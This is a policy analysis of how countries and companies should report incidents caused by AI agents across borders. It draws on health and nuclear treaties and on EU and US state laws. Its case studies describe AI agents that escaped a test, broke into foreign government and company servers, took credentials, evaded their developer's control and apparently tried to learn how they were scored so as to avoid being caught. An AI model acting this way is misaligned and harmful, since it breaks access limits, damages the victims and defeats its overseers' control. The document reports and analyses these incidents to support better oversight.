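- Most of the reporting duties depend on confirmed harm. A company may see its model's weights being stolen but have no way to see what the thieves do with them.
- The rules treat incidents one at a time, so a series of small ones may never count.
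- Some thresholds are legal concepts that are hard to apply quickly. An engineer in the middle of an incident can hardly decide whether it infringes EU law on fundamental rights.

Better thresholds alone would not settle whether an incident needs an international response. Gomez and colleagues argue that any threshold depends on shared definitions and on data that companies mostly keep to themselves.

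### Three cases under the health test

Nobody has published an official assessment of the Medicare breach, the Hugging Face break-in or the attempt on Library and Archives Canada under either test. Applying Annex 2 requires reading "public health impact" as harm to computer systems and the people who depend on them. The closest equivalent to the risk of travel and trade restrictions is the risk that countries block a company's services or traffic.

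Each column below uses a date when someone outside the operator could have made the decision: the day Services Australia confirmed the flaw, the day Hugging Face went public, and the day Transluce published its findings on Canada. A dagger (†) marks a judgement made for this comparison.

| Question | Medicare portal, 15 September | Hugging Face, 16 July | Library and Archives Canada, 30 September |
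|---|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | No † | Yes † | No |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes † | Yes † | Yes † |
| Significant risk of international spread? | Yes † | Yes † | Unclear † |
| Significant risk of restrictions? | No † | No † | No † |
| Result | Notify | Notify | Notify or reassess |

The Medicare breach qualifies for an international response even though it does not count as serious. An American company's agent had entered a foreign government's server, and the same company's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so it was reasonable to suspect that other countries had been affected. The Hugging Face attack qualifies more clearly because researchers around the world download software from its platform.

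Whether the Canadian attempt spread depends on how the incident is defined. The thirteen failed attack requests could not spread anywhere, but if the incident is a group of agents trying the same thing on government websites in several countries, it had already spread. The assessment of its seriousness rests on the Canadian government's statement that it had no indication of a compromise, reported in Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

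### The same cases under the AI framework

| Criterion | Medicare portal, 15 September | Hugging Face, 16 July | Library and Archives Canada, 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI a cause? | Yes | Yes | Probably † |
| 2. In scope? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Immediate escalation? | No † | Unclear † | Unclear † |
| 4. Part of a pattern? | Probably † | Not known | Probably † |
| 5. Severity | Level 2 or 3 † | Level 3 or 4 † | No known harm |
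| 6. Cross-border coordination? | Only as part of a group † | Yes † | No † |
| 7. Irreversible, with effects abroad? | No † | Not reached | No † |
| 8. Relevant near miss? | Yes † | Not reached | No † |
| Outcome | Alert alone, escalate as part of a group | Escalate | Discard if judged alone |

The result for the Medicare breach depends on the fourth criterion. The breach alone harmed one country and had apparently stopped, so it would lead to an alert at most. The breach and the Hugging Face break-in together harmed two countries, so considering them together would lead to escalation.

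Incidents can be combined if they share a cause and fall within a time limit, which is about 30 days for a common technical fault, 60 days for a similar kind of use, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. The two break-ins happened about three weeks apart and both came from agents under test, so the 60-day limit would cover them. But Services Australia confirmed the flaw 64 days after the Hugging Face attack, and the framework does not specify which date the limit runs from.

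On 15 September, Services Australia also did not know that the agent had retrieved credentials, or that OpenAI's agents had been active at three other Australian bodies. Some facts were still in dispute when Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that OpenAI's published account did not then support his statement that the agent had written files to the server. OpenAI confirmed his statement four days later.

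In the Hugging Face incident, the missing fact was the operator's identity. On 16 July, nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that anyone was able to stop the agents, and OpenAI did not begin stopping the runs until three days later. This met the third condition for immediate escalation, read literally. But Gomez and colleagues did not read the condition literally in a similar case, in which an unidentified operator's agent published an attack on a software developer who had rejected its code. They assumed that someone could still intervene.

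A literal reading would turn the 13 failed requests in Canada into an international emergency, because the operator there is also unknown. The paper's reading avoids that absurd result, but it seems too relaxed for the Hugging Face incident, where hundreds of agents had been at work and might have been moving on to other targets. A sensible compromise would be to escalate when the operator is unknown and the agents have already gained control of important systems.

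Even without that condition, the Hugging Face case justified escalation at the cross-border check on 16 July, because the agents held stolen credentials and stopping them might have required action in any country. Once OpenAI came forward on 21 July, it was clear that the operator and the victim were in the same country and that the runs were ending. If the harm was at Level 3, an alert would have been enough from then on. An assessor should be able to lower the response as easily as raise it.

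### False alarms and late warnings

The health test produces many false alarms. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tried it on 175 past disease events. One investigator applied the four questions using only what was known at the time, and three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 events the experts picked, but also 80 of the other 129, so almost two in three reports would have been unnecessary.

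Edelstein and colleagues think this trade-off is worthwhile because missing a dangerous outbreak is much worse than reading an unnecessary report. But they add that it works only while there are few reports. According to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*, the United States had 24 events on the WHO's secure site by December 2011, about five a year. The real false-alarm rate may also be lower than in the study, since officials would normally filter out the weakest cases before applying the test.

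AI agents could generate far more reports, since they sent more than 200,000 requests to a single US government website in one day. A test for AI incidents would have to be stricter, and Edelstein's results suggest tightening the criteria for what counts as unusual or serious. The investigator's answers matched the experts' view only 58% of the time on whether an event was unusual and 50% on whether it was serious, compared with 96% on travel and trade restrictions and 81% on spread. The test could list concrete signs of a serious AI incident, such as administrator access or stolen credentials, but it should keep some flexibility because a fixed list would miss new kinds of incidents.

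Late warnings also do harm, as when OpenAI said nothing about the Medicare flaw for a month. If an alert on 12 August had turned out to be wrong, it would have taken up only some staff time at Services Australia. A mistaken call for joint action does much more harm, because it takes up emergency staff in several countries and may lead governments to block a service for no reason.

The threshold for an alert should therefore be much lower than the threshold for escalation. Gomez and colleagues separate the two, but in their framework an incident triggers an alert only after passing through most of the steps. When an agent is confirmed to have entered another country's government systems, it would be simpler to alert that country first and assess severity afterwards.

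A low threshold works only if the right office hears about the incident. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* gathered answers from 121 offices in late 2019. Most knew how to notify the WHO, but they had trouble getting information or cooperation from other ministries. Australia's AI Safety Institute had the same problem with the Medicare breach, which it heard about late.

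### Near misses and patterns of small incidents

A severity scale measures harm that has happened, so a near miss scores low however dangerous it was. In January 2026, security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. It held around 1.5 million access tokens, some of them for agent accounts with financial permissions. The company secured the database within hours. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at Level 2 or 3 and the possible harm at Level 4 or 5. The incident met only the last of their criteria for an international response.

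That criterion requires the assessor to imagine what would have happened if the attempt had succeeded. At Library and Archives Canada, probably not much would have happened, since the agents were after divorce records from before the First World War. But the target is a poor guide to the danger here. According to Information Age, the agent that entered the Medicare portal had just failed at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and it got into the portal because that website had a flaw it could use.

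It also matters why an attempt failed. There may be little to report if a website's defences worked as intended, but if the agent gave up or ran out of time, the next agent might get in. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet distinguish between these cases.

Grouping small incidents strengthens the case for an international response only if some of them caused harm. The attempts in New Mexico, at Data USA and in Canada all took place in late May and early June, but they failed and did no damage. Together they were still a useful warning, because they showed that agents with ordinary research tasks were turning to hacking about three weeks before one of them entered the Medicare portal.

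No government could have acted on that warning, because outside researchers did not find the attempts until September. By then even the 90-day limit had passed, and the framework has no way to reopen a group when someone finds older evidence. A company can spot incidents with a shared technical cause in its own systems, but finding the same behaviour across several companies' models would take a central body with access to all their records. The companies have little reason to volunteer those records.

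For ongoing low-level harm, such as the psychological effects of chatbots, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the rate. Banks already do this with fraud. They expect some losses and investigate when losses exceed a set limit. The same approach might suit AI agents. An operator would count how often its agents try to get past access controls per thousand runs and report a sudden rise, whether or not any attempt succeeded. If OpenAI had kept such a count, it might have seen a rise in late May.

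## How the rules on outbreaks and nuclear accidents make countries warn each other

No worldwide treaty obliges a government to warn other countries about an incident caused by an AI agent, so Australia had to rely on OpenAI to write to it. Governments do have to warn each other about disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. The country where people fall ill must report an outbreak, and the country that has authority over the reactor must report a nuclear accident.

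### How a health warning travels

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states, according to the health policy magazine Think Global Health. A country that finds a dangerous outbreak tells the World Health Organization (WHO), which decides who else needs to know. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reprints the treaty with the latest changes marked.

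Messages go through the national focal points. A focal point has to write to the WHO, gather information from hospitals, border posts and other ministries, and pass on what the WHO sends back. The WHO must keep its own contact points open at all times. Both sides confirm their contact details once a year.

*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that national officials have 48 hours to assess an event with the Annex 2 test. If it qualifies, they have another 24 hours to notify the WHO "by the most efficient means of communication available". A country can therefore take three days without breaking a rule, not counting the time a clinic or district office takes to alert the capital. According to the article, this local stage will probably affect speed more than anything the capital does.

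The first notice can be incomplete, but the country must keep sending the information it has, such as laboratory results, case and death counts, and what help it needs.

Countries also have to report some dangers outside their own territory. If a government has evidence that infected people, disease-carrying animals or contaminated goods have crossed a border, it must tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. In May 2026, for example, the UK told the WHO about an illness on a Dutch ship in the Atlantic.

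The WHO can act on reports from doctors, journalists or anyone else without waiting for a government to come forward, but it must first ask the country concerned to verify them. The country then has 24 hours to reply and share the information it has. According to the WHO's *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship* (2026), WHO staff screened 224,000 items from official sources and the media in 2025 and identified 116 major events, 70 of which needed an immediate response.

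In return for reporting, a country gets some confidentiality. Unless the country agrees otherwise, the WHO may not make its report generally available to other governments until one of these conditions applies:

- The WHO has declared an international emergency.
- It has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries.
- There is evidence that control measures are unlikely to work, or that the country lacks the capacity to carry them out.
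- The movement of people or goods calls for international measures at once.

Even then, the WHO must consult the country first, though it doesn't need the country's consent. It can release information to the public only if other information about the event is already publicly available and people need a reliable account.

### The 2024 amendments

WHO members adopted amendments on 1 June 2024 that took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Four countries that had rejected earlier amendments got an extra year.

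The amendments changed the warning procedure only slightly. Each country now needs a national authority to coordinate the rules at home, as well as a focal point to send messages. A country that knows too little to complete the test "should" now consult the WHO, where the old text said "may". Likewise, if a country turns down the WHO's help in a serious outbreak, the WHO now "should", rather than "may", share what it knows with other governments. The deadlines stayed at 24 hours. The more visible change was a new, higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that threatens to overwhelm health systems in several countries.

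The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline (Aboulenein, 2025, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*). Argentina also rejected them. Both countries have also moved to leave the WHO, but the older version of the treaty still binds them, according to Think Global Health. The United States would be the most important country to include in an equivalent treaty for AI agents, because most of the operators identified so far are American.

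### What Chernobyl added

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later, radiation set off alarms at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials worked out that the radiation had come from elsewhere and asked Moscow about it. The Soviet news agency admitted the accident that evening.

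Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The country responsible must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, and the states that may be affected, which it can notify directly or through the IAEA. The IAEA then informs other countries and relevant international organizations.

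The duty covers accidents at the country's own facilities and at those run by private companies under its "jurisdiction or control". The country first reports the time, place and nature of the accident. It then sends further details "as then available", including the assumed or established cause and how the release is likely to develop. Like the IHR, the convention requires a contact point open at all times.

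The convention has some large gaps:

- **No deadline in hours.** "Forthwith" is a strong word, but a government can argue about what it means.
- **No definition of a significant release.** The country that had the accident makes the first judgement about whether it matters to others.
- **No duty to report accidents with nuclear weapons.** States may report these voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers have said they will.
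- **No power to chase rumours.** The IAEA passes on what it receives, but the convention gives it no right to demand an answer about an accident that nobody has reported.

Under the convention, an affected country can ask for more information, but only a state that is already providing some has to respond. A government that says nothing breaches its duty to notify, but it has no separate duty to answer questions. The IHR are much stronger on this point. The convention lets countries take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless they opted out when joining, but that would come long after the warning was useful.

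### How quickly countries report outbreaks

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) covers 347 outbreaks around the world. The median time from the first illness to discovery was 20 days. It took 32 days for anyone to tell the public and 49 for the WHO to publish a report.

Discovery of outbreaks sped up after the current IHR took effect in June 2007. On any given day, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered than before. The paper calls this an 84% cut in the delay, but the figure is an increase in the rate of discovery, and the delay itself would have fallen by less. Public communication did not speed up by a statistically significant amount.

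It is hard to say how much of the faster discovery was due to the treaty. When Kluberg and colleagues repeated the comparison using other years as the dividing line, they found the biggest improvement around 2005, two years before the rules applied. Internet use was spreading, and the SARS epidemic of 2003 had frightened governments into watching more closely. The study also took its list of outbreaks from the WHO's published reports, so it leaves out any that countries managed to hide.

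The best figures on notification come from Africa. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) covers 296 outbreaks between 2017 and 2019. National authorities learned of an outbreak a median of 8 days after the first case and notified the WHO a median of 3 days later. Three days is the most the treaty allows, and a quarter of the notifications took nine days or more. The treaty may not have required countries to report some of these outbreaks, and many records lacked the dates needed to measure the delay.

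Governments that learn of outbreaks sooner do not necessarily report them sooner. Between 2017 and 2019, the median time to detection fell from 14 days to 4, while the time to notification rose from 1 day to 4. Notification may have slowed because better surveillance picks up more doubtful cases, which take longer to assess.

The worst failures have come before anyone recognised the disease. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa began in December 2013, but the authorities did not declare it until March 2014. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026, genetic sequencing points to a start in February, but the declaration came on 15 May. ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reports that health workers blamed some early cases on malaria and typhoid, and that the first tests looked for a more common type of Ebola. The starting date is still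 disputed, according to allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026). By 17 November, the epidemic had caused more than 11,000 reported cases and 5,400 deaths, according to WHO (2026). A 24-hour deadline did not help in the three months before the declaration, because it starts only once officials have assessed an event.

Official reviews have also blamed the WHO. It declared the West African epidemic an international emergency on 8 August 2014, more than four months after learning of it. A panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable.

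The WHO used its right to ask questions at the start of the Covid-19 outbreak, when it asked China on 1 January 2020 about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Chinese officials provided information on 3 January, later than the treaty allows but still fairly quickly. The independent panel led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark found that the WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January instead of 30 January. The panel also wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about possible pandemics immediately, without a government's approval, but the 2024 amendments did not give it that power.

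### Why a country might keep quiet

South Africa reported a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, soon named Omicron, to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Within two days Britain had halted flights from six countries in southern Africa, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too. The variant was already spreading elsewhere when South Africa reported it. Dutch laboratories later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November. Southern Africa faced the restrictions because it had good laboratories and was open about their results.

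Article 43 of the IHR restricts this. A country may go beyond the WHO's advice, but its measures must rest on scientific evidence and must not restrict travel more than reasonable alternatives would. If it turns travellers away or holds them for more than 24 hours, it must explain its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours of doing so. The WHO can then ask it to reconsider.

WHO can do little more than ask governments to reconsider disproportionate restrictions. Think Global Health points out that governments face no consequences for imposing them, and that neither the 2024 amendments nor the new Pandemic Agreement addressed this. The Stocking panel had raised the problem in 2015, after nearly a quarter of WHO members imposed Ebola restrictions that went beyond its advice. The panel suggested rewarding countries that report outbreaks, perhaps with insurance against the economic damage.

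The pattern repeated in 2026, when several countries restricted travel from Uganda after it reported Ebola cases in May. allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026) quotes the WHO's head calling the restrictions unnecessary, since Uganda was reporting openly. The title of AFP's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026) indicates that Uganda also complained about them.

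By October, Uganda was free of Ebola but worried about neighbouring Congo. Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026) reports that Uganda stopped travellers who had been in Congo from passing through, after two such travellers tested positive on reaching Kenya and Nigeria. A government's view of travel bans seems to depend on whether the disease is inside or outside its borders. Uganda may have had good reason for a ban this time, because infected people were travelling through the country. Think Global Health accepts that banning all travel restrictions may be neither realistic nor desirable.

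### Which country should give the warning about an AI agent

In an outbreak, the patients and the evidence are normally in the same country, so it makes sense for that country to report. When an AI agent causes an incident, the damage and the evidence can be in different countries. After the Medicare breach, the damaged server was in Australia and the records of what the agent had done were in the United States. If the IHR had been copied word for word for AI incidents, Australia would have had to notify others of a break-in it knew nothing about. The United States would have had to give a warning only under the weaker rule on dangers abroad.

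The nuclear convention fits better here. It places the duty to warn on the country with authority over the source, which for an AI agent is the home state. It would also make clear which country has that duty when the operator and the developer come from different countries. If the UK's AI Security Institute ran an American model that broke into a French server, Britain would have to warn France.

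But the nuclear rule fails when nobody knows whose agent it is. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI connected it to its own tests only on 20 July. During those four days, no home state could have given a warning. The affected state would have had to tell other countries what to look for, as in the IHR. An AI agreement would therefore need to require the home state to warn the victims it knows about, and the affected state to warn everyone else when the source is unknown.

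Host states should have a smaller duty, modelled on the IHR rule about dangers abroad. Portugal's web archive carried the requests that agents aimed at Library and Archives Canada. If the archive's staff had noticed and told the Portuguese authorities, the authorities could easily have sent Ottawa a short message. It would be unreasonable to expect the staff to inspect all the archive's traffic for such cases, so the duty should keep the IHR rule's words "as far as practicable".

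### Duties that would carry over

The duty to keep a contact point open at all hours is the easiest to copy, because many countries already have a national cyber security team that could take it on. A health focal point mainly deals with the WHO, but this office would also have to take calls from companies, since the first call about an AI agent is likely to come from a foreign company. It would also need the power to wake officials in other ministries. Health focal points often lack that power, though the new national authorities under the 2024 amendments may help to fix this.

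A short deadline would also work, provided the first report can be incomplete. The IHR's limits for assessment and notification total 72 hours, and meeting that deadline would have brought OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach forward by almost four weeks. The nuclear convention's list of what to report needs little adaptation. A first report could state when the agent entered, which system it reached, who was running it, whether it was still active, and what it was known to have taken.

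The company should also state in the report what it has not checked yet. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have avoided the mistake in its email if it had written that the search for stolen credentials was unfinished.

A company should warn the victim directly and tell its own government at the same time. Sending every warning through governments would be a mistake, because the African figures show that a single handover, from a national authority to the WHO, can take days. Once told, the government could warn countries that the company had not thought of and check that the victim had received the message.

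The duty to answer questions may be the most useful, because a victim sees so little. OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until 19 July. If the US government had asked the main American AI companies on 16 July whether the agents attacking Hugging Face were theirs, and given them 24 hours to reply, OpenAI's staff might have looked two or three days sooner, while agents were still active inside the company's network. In a cross-border incident, the affected state would ask each likely home state the same question.

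The IHR version is the one to copy, since it applies even to a government that has reported nothing. It would need limits, because a government could use questions about incidents to learn about a rival's models. It seems fair to ask whether an agent came from a particular company, whether it has stopped and what it took, but not how the company trained it.

Third parties already do much of the reporting. Transluce and other outside researchers found the failed attacks on the Canadian archive and the scanning of the UN's statistics portal, but no company or government had a duty to answer them. Under a rule like the IHR's, a central office would assess such a finding and send it to the home state, which would have to reply within a day. This would also help the companies, because some of the findings are uncertain and a prompt denial with evidence would settle them.

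The office would need people to sift the reports. The WHO's figures for 2025 work out at roughly one major event for every 1,900 items screened, and records of web traffic would probably contain even more noise. The office should also be willing to keep a researcher's name confidential. The IHR allow the WHO to do so only where it is "duly justified", and that limit might discourage an employee from reporting their own company.

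### Where the comparison breaks down

Health officials can test patients, and governments license and inspect nuclear reactors. But when a company's AI agent breaks into a foreign server, the company's home government may have only the company's account to pass on to other countries. This is probably the most serious difference between AI incidents and outbreaks or nuclear accidents, but a national reporting law can fix it.

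AI has no equivalent to the WHO, but governments can manage contact points, deadlines and direct questions between themselves, as long as someone keeps the list of telephone numbers. Only screening third-party reports and sharing information confidentially really require a central body.

Security secrets are harder to deal with, because a description of how an agent got into a server may help the next attacker, whereas a warning about an outbreak doesn't help anyone cause another one. The home state's intelligence agencies might also be interested in that description. If OpenAI had sent the details of the Medicare flaw through the American government, that government would have known about a flaw in an Australian server before Australia did. Close allies might tolerate that, but China and the United States would not accept it from each other. Governments should therefore pass on only the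 fact of the break-in and its likely effects, and the technical details should go straight to the victim.

Confidentiality could also hide incidents just because they are embarrassing. Under the IHR, a report stays private until certain conditions apply. Reports about AI agents could work the same way with different conditions, for example staying private until the victim has repaired the flaw or the agent has reached a second country. A fixed end date for confidentiality would help, since a victim might leave a flaw open for months.

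Governments would probably also want to exempt AI agents used by their own militaries and intelligence services, much as the nuclear convention leaves out weapons. That would be a large exception, but an agreement covering only commercial and research agents would still have applied to every case described so far.

Without penalties, an AI agreement would be weaker, as the IHR has been, though the incentives are slightly different. An affected state has little reason to hide a break-in by somebody else's agent. Australia, for example, lost nothing obvious by announcing the Medicare breach. The operator has more reason to stay silent, and so perhaps does its home state, which may want to protect an important company. But both run some risk of exposure, because agents leave traces on websites that neither controls.

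The equivalent of a travel ban would be for other countries to block a company's services after it reported an incident. A rule against all such blocks would go too far, because cutting off a single operator may stop its agents, whereas closing the border to southern Africa could not stop a variant that was already in Europe. A more sensible rule would allow a block while agents are still active or the operator refuses to answer, and would require the blocking government to give its reasons within 48 hours and lift the block once the danger has passed. A company that reports promptly and shuts its agents down would then have less reason to fear a block.

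## What AI law requires companies to report, and to whom

No treaty requires governments to warn each other about AI agents, so a foreign victim mostly depends on what companies have to report. Four laws set reporting requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models. The EU's AI Act has applied to these developers since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

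Under all four, the company reports to an official body. None obliges it to tell the organisation whose computers its agent entered.

### The four laws side by side

The AI Act itself sets no deadline in days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, under which a provider must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can choose to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all done so, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

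The American laws closely resemble each other. California's came first, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition of a reportable incident. The Illinois details below come from the engrossed bill, so the signed law may differ, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the start date and the agency in charge.

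| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same as California |
| What counts | "Serious incidents", mainly serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights | "Critical safety incidents", of four kinds, three of which require actual harm | The same as California | The same as California |
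| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline in the code | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Recipient | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
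| Must the recipient tell other countries? | No, but it may share under confidentiality agreements | No; it may tell state bodies and the federal government | No; it may tell "other governmental entities" | No; it may tell state bodies and the federal government |

The code gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, perhaps because it may still be spreading. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

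The first report to the AI Office must cover the dates, the harm, the victim, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company can leave gaps if it records them. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These rules would have suited the Medicare breach, where OpenAI spent a month preparing a complete account. But a company can name the victim in its report without contacting them.

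The American reports contain much less information. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. An official couldn't determine from these items which country to contact.

The duty to report falls on the model's developer, even if another organisation was running the agent. Fischer and Presta describe a case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Google told the public almost two months later, after a newspaper asked about it. The lab was the operator, but none of these laws would require it to report because it was running someone else's model. The same gap affects open-weight models, whose developers may never hear what an agent did with them.

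### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU about Hugging Face?

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. It is less clear whether OpenAI was legally required to do so.

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

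- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

No one died in the Hugging Face incident, and a platform for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. A lawyer could argue that the clean-up amounted to serious harm to property, or that the private data the agents took included Europeans' personal details. Either argument might work, but DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

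The code is more helpful because its five-day deadline explicitly covers cyberattacks. Fischer and Presta add that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. But the code is voluntary and the guidelines are not binding, so neither can extend the definition in the Act. OpenAI would have looked foolish signing the code and then denying that an attack by hundreds of agents was a serious breach, but a developer that had not signed could make that argument more easily.

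The rules for models still under test are also disputed. The duty to report applies once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

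OpenAI can argue that it planned a contained test and that an accident should not change the test's legal status. But the agents spent days inside a real company's servers, so the conditions were real. The agents also ran on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. If Sol was on the EU market by then, the exemption would be harder to claim for its part in the attack. The law's purpose favours reporting, but its wording gives a company room not to report.

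A second report concerned OpenAI's agents, which had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts there, mostly messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody had shown any measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when OpenAI sent it, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

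### Why the state laws probably missed it

The American definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

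A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

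The agents at Hugging Face carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. This type of conduct fits the definition very well, but its scale does not, because the first three parts of the definition all require harm that did not occur.

California's legislature amended SB 53 to narrow some incident categories to those that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

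The remaining part of the definition concerns deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analysed it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, soon after the break-in became public. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but might also have simply used every available means to finish the task. They considered it arguable that the test was not "designed to elicit" this behaviour, since OpenAI wanted to see the models hack practice software, not a real company. They were most doubtful that the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, because it caused no injuries and limited financial loss.

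METR later found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, which looks like an attempt to avoid getting caught cheating and strengthens the case that they used deception. But the last condition would still be hard to meet, because a prosecutor would have to connect a break-in at a software platform to the possibility of mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

According to GovAI, California officials similarly said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident if the governor had signed it. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, but since the attack have publicly called for SB 53 to be stronger.

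Arnold and Llerena have a good objection to requiring companies to determine whether an agent was deceptive, or whether an incident points to a greater danger, before they report it. A company often cannot tell until someone has investigated, and reporting is supposed to start that investigation.

### The Medicare breach under the same rules

The Medicare breach fits even less well. Nobody was hurt, the portal held statistics, and nothing published suggests that the agent tried to deceive OpenAI. The agent got past an Australian website's restrictions, whereas the fourth part of the American definition concerns a developer's own controls.

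Under EU law, the agent's break-in might count as a serious cybersecurity breach. But OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release, which raises the market and testing questions again. The "fundamental rights" part of the definition would also be hard to apply, because it refers to obligations under EU law and the server belonged to an Australian agency.

If the breach had been a reportable incident, a report would have been due at least two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 9 September. OpenAI had recorded the entry by 11 August, American time. Counting from that date, the five days under the EU code would have ended on 16 August, and California's 15 days on 26 August. The 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow would have ended on 14 August if their laws had been in force.

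But all those reports would have gone to officials in Brussels, Sacramento, New York or Illinois. OpenAI could have met every deadline and still left the Australian agency with an unfixed flaw in its server, unless one of those officials decided to pass a report on.

### What Washington asks for

With no clear federal duty to report such break-ins, the White House has made demands of its own since October.

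Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for this.

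"Must" is misleading here if no statute requires companies to report. A company that did not report by the deadline might anger the White House, but it is hard to see what fine it would face.

In mid-October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting.

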